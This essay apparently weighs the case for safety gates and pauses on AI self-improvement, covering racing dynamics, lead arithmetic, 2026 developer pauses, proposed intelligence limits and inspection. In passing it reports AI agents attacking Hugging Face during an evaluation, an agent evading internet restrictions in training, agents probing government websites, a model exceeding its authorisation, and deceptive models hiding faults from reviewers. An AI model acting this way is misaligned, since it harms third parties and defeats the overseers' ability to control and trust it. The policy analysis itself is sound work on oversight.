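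The case for waiting therefore depends on what reviewers can find. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Waiting is probably more useful now than it was in 2023, although a model that is good at deception can hide its faults from reviewers.

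A gate also gives human oversight time to catch up. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they became more capable. A developer could use AI systems as monitors and continue development, but monitors from the same line of models might share the fault they were meant to find.

A delay can do far less harm than a permanent loss of control. A three-month review postpones the benefits of superintelligence, but if it lowers the chance of losing them forever by one percentage point, it is worthwhile for anyone who counts more than 25 years of them. One objection is that some people who might otherwise have lived would die during the delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This objection is much stronger against long delays. For the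 same one-point reduction, a five-year wait is worthwhile only to someone who counts more than 500 years of benefits.

### Reasons to carry on

One objection to keeping a gate is that rivals will continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI leaders that progress may soon need to slow down, although no company can slow down alone without putting itself at a serious disadvantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by continuing, whether or not the other slows down, even though both would prefer a mutual slowdown to both continuing.

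Some developers describe a different problem, in which each would slow down if it could be sure that the others were doing the same. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If this uncertainty is the obstacle, reliable inspection might be enough to remove it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would cheat even if it trusted the others to comply, so an agreement would also need penalties. Public statements can't show which problem the companies face, because a company that planned to cheat would say the same things.

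A second objection is that a careless developer might overtake a careful leader. Suppose the careful developer's superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without safety reviews and a 4 percent chance with them, while the careless rival's has a 10 percent chance. Without reviews, the careful developer is certain to finish first. If the reviews give the rival one chance in ten of winning, the overall risk falls from 5 to 4.6 percent. If they give it one chance in five, the risk rises to 5.2 percent.

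But if the rival is no more dangerous than the leader would be without reviews, both have a 5 percent risk, and reviews can't increase the total risk however often the rival wins. So the objection applies only to a developer that is considerably safer than its rivals, and every developer can easily believe this about itself.

Amodei also thinks that a leading company has more influence, because other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He calls this a "race to the top". But he accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is behind still has this influence, though less of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this weakens the reason to lead, since a company can set an example from second place without encouraging everyone else to race towards superintelligence.

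Häggström rejects the whole calculation because he holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever competitors do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which Scott Alexander has argued against. If a rival would reach superintelligence on the same date anyway, stopping alone would not delay it. But a company that stopped could still persuade governments that the danger was real, because few companies would give up their main business for publicity.

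### What a six-month lead can pay for

Suppose a developer reaches each level of algorithmic efficiency six months before a rival that has no gate. If the developer stops all capability research for a three-month review before each of its next two rounds of self-improvement, its lead shrinks to three months after the first review and disappears after the second. A third review would put it three months behind.

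A six-month lead is a generous assumption. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer also has to guess how far behind its rivals are, since most automated research happens out of public view. If it thinks the nearest rival is three to nine months behind, it can't be sure it would still be ahead after even one three-month review.

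A lead lasts longer if research continues with the previous model during a wait, as under the waiting periods Amodei proposes. In the earlier examples, each 60-day wait set research back by only 12 or 30 days, so a six-month lead could cover about 15 waits in the first case or six in the second.

Faster progress makes each month of lead worth more. The table assumes that efficiency normally triples every year and that the rival follows the same path six months later.

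| Pace of progress | Leader's advantage in efficiency | After one three-month review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | none |
| Twice as fast | 3 times | 1.7 times | none |
| Five times as fast | 16 times | 4 times | none |
| Ten times as fast | 243 times | 16 times | none |

As research accelerates, a developer that stays six months ahead moves to lower rows of the table. Greenblatt roughly equates each tenfold gain with 1.2 standard deviations of ability, so a six-month lead would equal about 0.3 standard deviations at the normal pace of research and 2.9 at ten times that pace. A leader could hope to use such an advantage to defend against a careless rival's systems, or to have AI do years of safety research before the rival caught up.

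A developer gives up most of its lead at the first review, so the pressure to skip it grows. But reviews also matter more, because more changes between them. A developer gains little protection from a lead it never uses for safety.

### What developers stopped in 2026

OpenAI stopped work twice after security incidents. In July, a large group of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote that month that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", although companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

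The second pause, in September, was broader. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, except for work it specifically allowed. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that it had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November. Either training had resumed by then or those models were nearly finished before the pause.

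OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's estimate that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. But Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March, so the delay reduced the company's commercial lead without interrupting the self-improvement loop.

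Anthropic's measures in November were closer to a real gate. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress is not good enough by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for part of the delay.

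| Measure | What stopped | How long | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | Release | February to June | Release gate |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Response to a security incident |
| OpenAI, September | Most training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | No fixed end date | Response to security incidents |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | Shelved | Release gate |
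| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Gate on self-improvement |
| Anthropic, each new frontier model | Use in capability research | 14 days | Gate on self-improvement |

OpenAI's pauses probably slowed self-improvement as well, but their purpose was to contain systems that had already misbehaved. They are good evidence that a developer will accept what OpenAI called a "real competitive cost" after a serious failure, but weaker evidence that it would stop before one.

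Anthropic's six-week training delay is better evidence of that. If all research stopped, the delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead or half of a three-month one. OpenAI and Google both released new models in November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the newly listed shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

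Outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic had planned to start in November. Tech Trenches objects that the company alone set the original date and will decide when its security is good enough. But Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

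Anthropic has not shown that it would wait much longer than 14 days. That is the only wait it has adopted on its own, and it wants the law to impose a longer one on everyone. Häggström regards this as a moral failure. It is also roughly what one would expect from a company that takes the risk seriously but fears losing its lead.

### What they said about slowing down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research, in case society needed them. They did not ask for a pause. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

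In September, Amodei went further, arguing that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable group of agents might do. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first.

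*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant somewhat less growth. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not join them. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a risky model without an agreement, but one company's delay does not slow research at the others.

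An endorsement commits a company to little. On 30 November, hours after Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control.

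### Holding rivals to the same gate

OpenAI wants companies to base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Pachocki had suggested in November that leading developers agree not to pass a set score until they could monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's published scores as 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models.

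A shared score would make it easier to tell when one developer had gone too far, but perplexity is a seriously flawed choice. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admitted perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while making its AI researchers much better in ways perplexity doesn't measure. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

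Amodei also says that some useful forms of coordination between competing companies are legally difficult and would require government support. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, shows that the government is willing to bring them together. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his plan for evaluators inside companies. But the accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves.

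A law could bind a company that refused to sign. UA.News reports that Amodei wants developers to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before release. Regulators could also block the training of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. These rules would cover training and internal use, the part of the self-improvement loop that a release gate does not cover.

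Existing laws are much weaker gates. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require leading developers to publish safety frameworks and model test results. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these laws sets a waiting period between model generations. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the legislators behind what they call the three strongest state laws described the year's incidents as a "warning shot". Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

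Governments can act quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. But both measures restricted access to finished models, so they were release gates.

American law would not bind Chinese developers. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks on AI. The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it gives neither side a way to inspect the other's training runs.

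ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down without such an agreement and probably keep its lead. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from the outputs of American models, from methods others have proved, and sometimes from stolen secrets. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the American lead might barely change.

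But self-improvement continues during a release delay. Limits on compute or on automated research would slow it, and ChinaTalk expects that they would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If each step takes ten times as much, a developer that gives up half its chips falls behind by less than a third of a step. This reasoning is less reassuring if Chinese developers automate their own research, since they would then depend less on following other developers. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which could slow Chinese developers without their agreement.

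Any of these arrangements would need inspectors who could tell whether a developer was keeping its gate closed. They could count the chips in a data centre and would probably notice a training run that used most of them for weeks. The 14-day rule is harder to check, because safety research is exempt and may use the same model and chips as capability research. Inspectors would need records of what the AI agents had worked on. Amodei's evaluators would have employee-level access, as bank supervisors in some countries do, so they could examine those records and question the staff.

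Inspectors would also have to work quickly. Inspections every three months might be enough at the normal pace of progress. At ten times that pace, a developer that secretly ignored its gate could be far ahead before they arrived.
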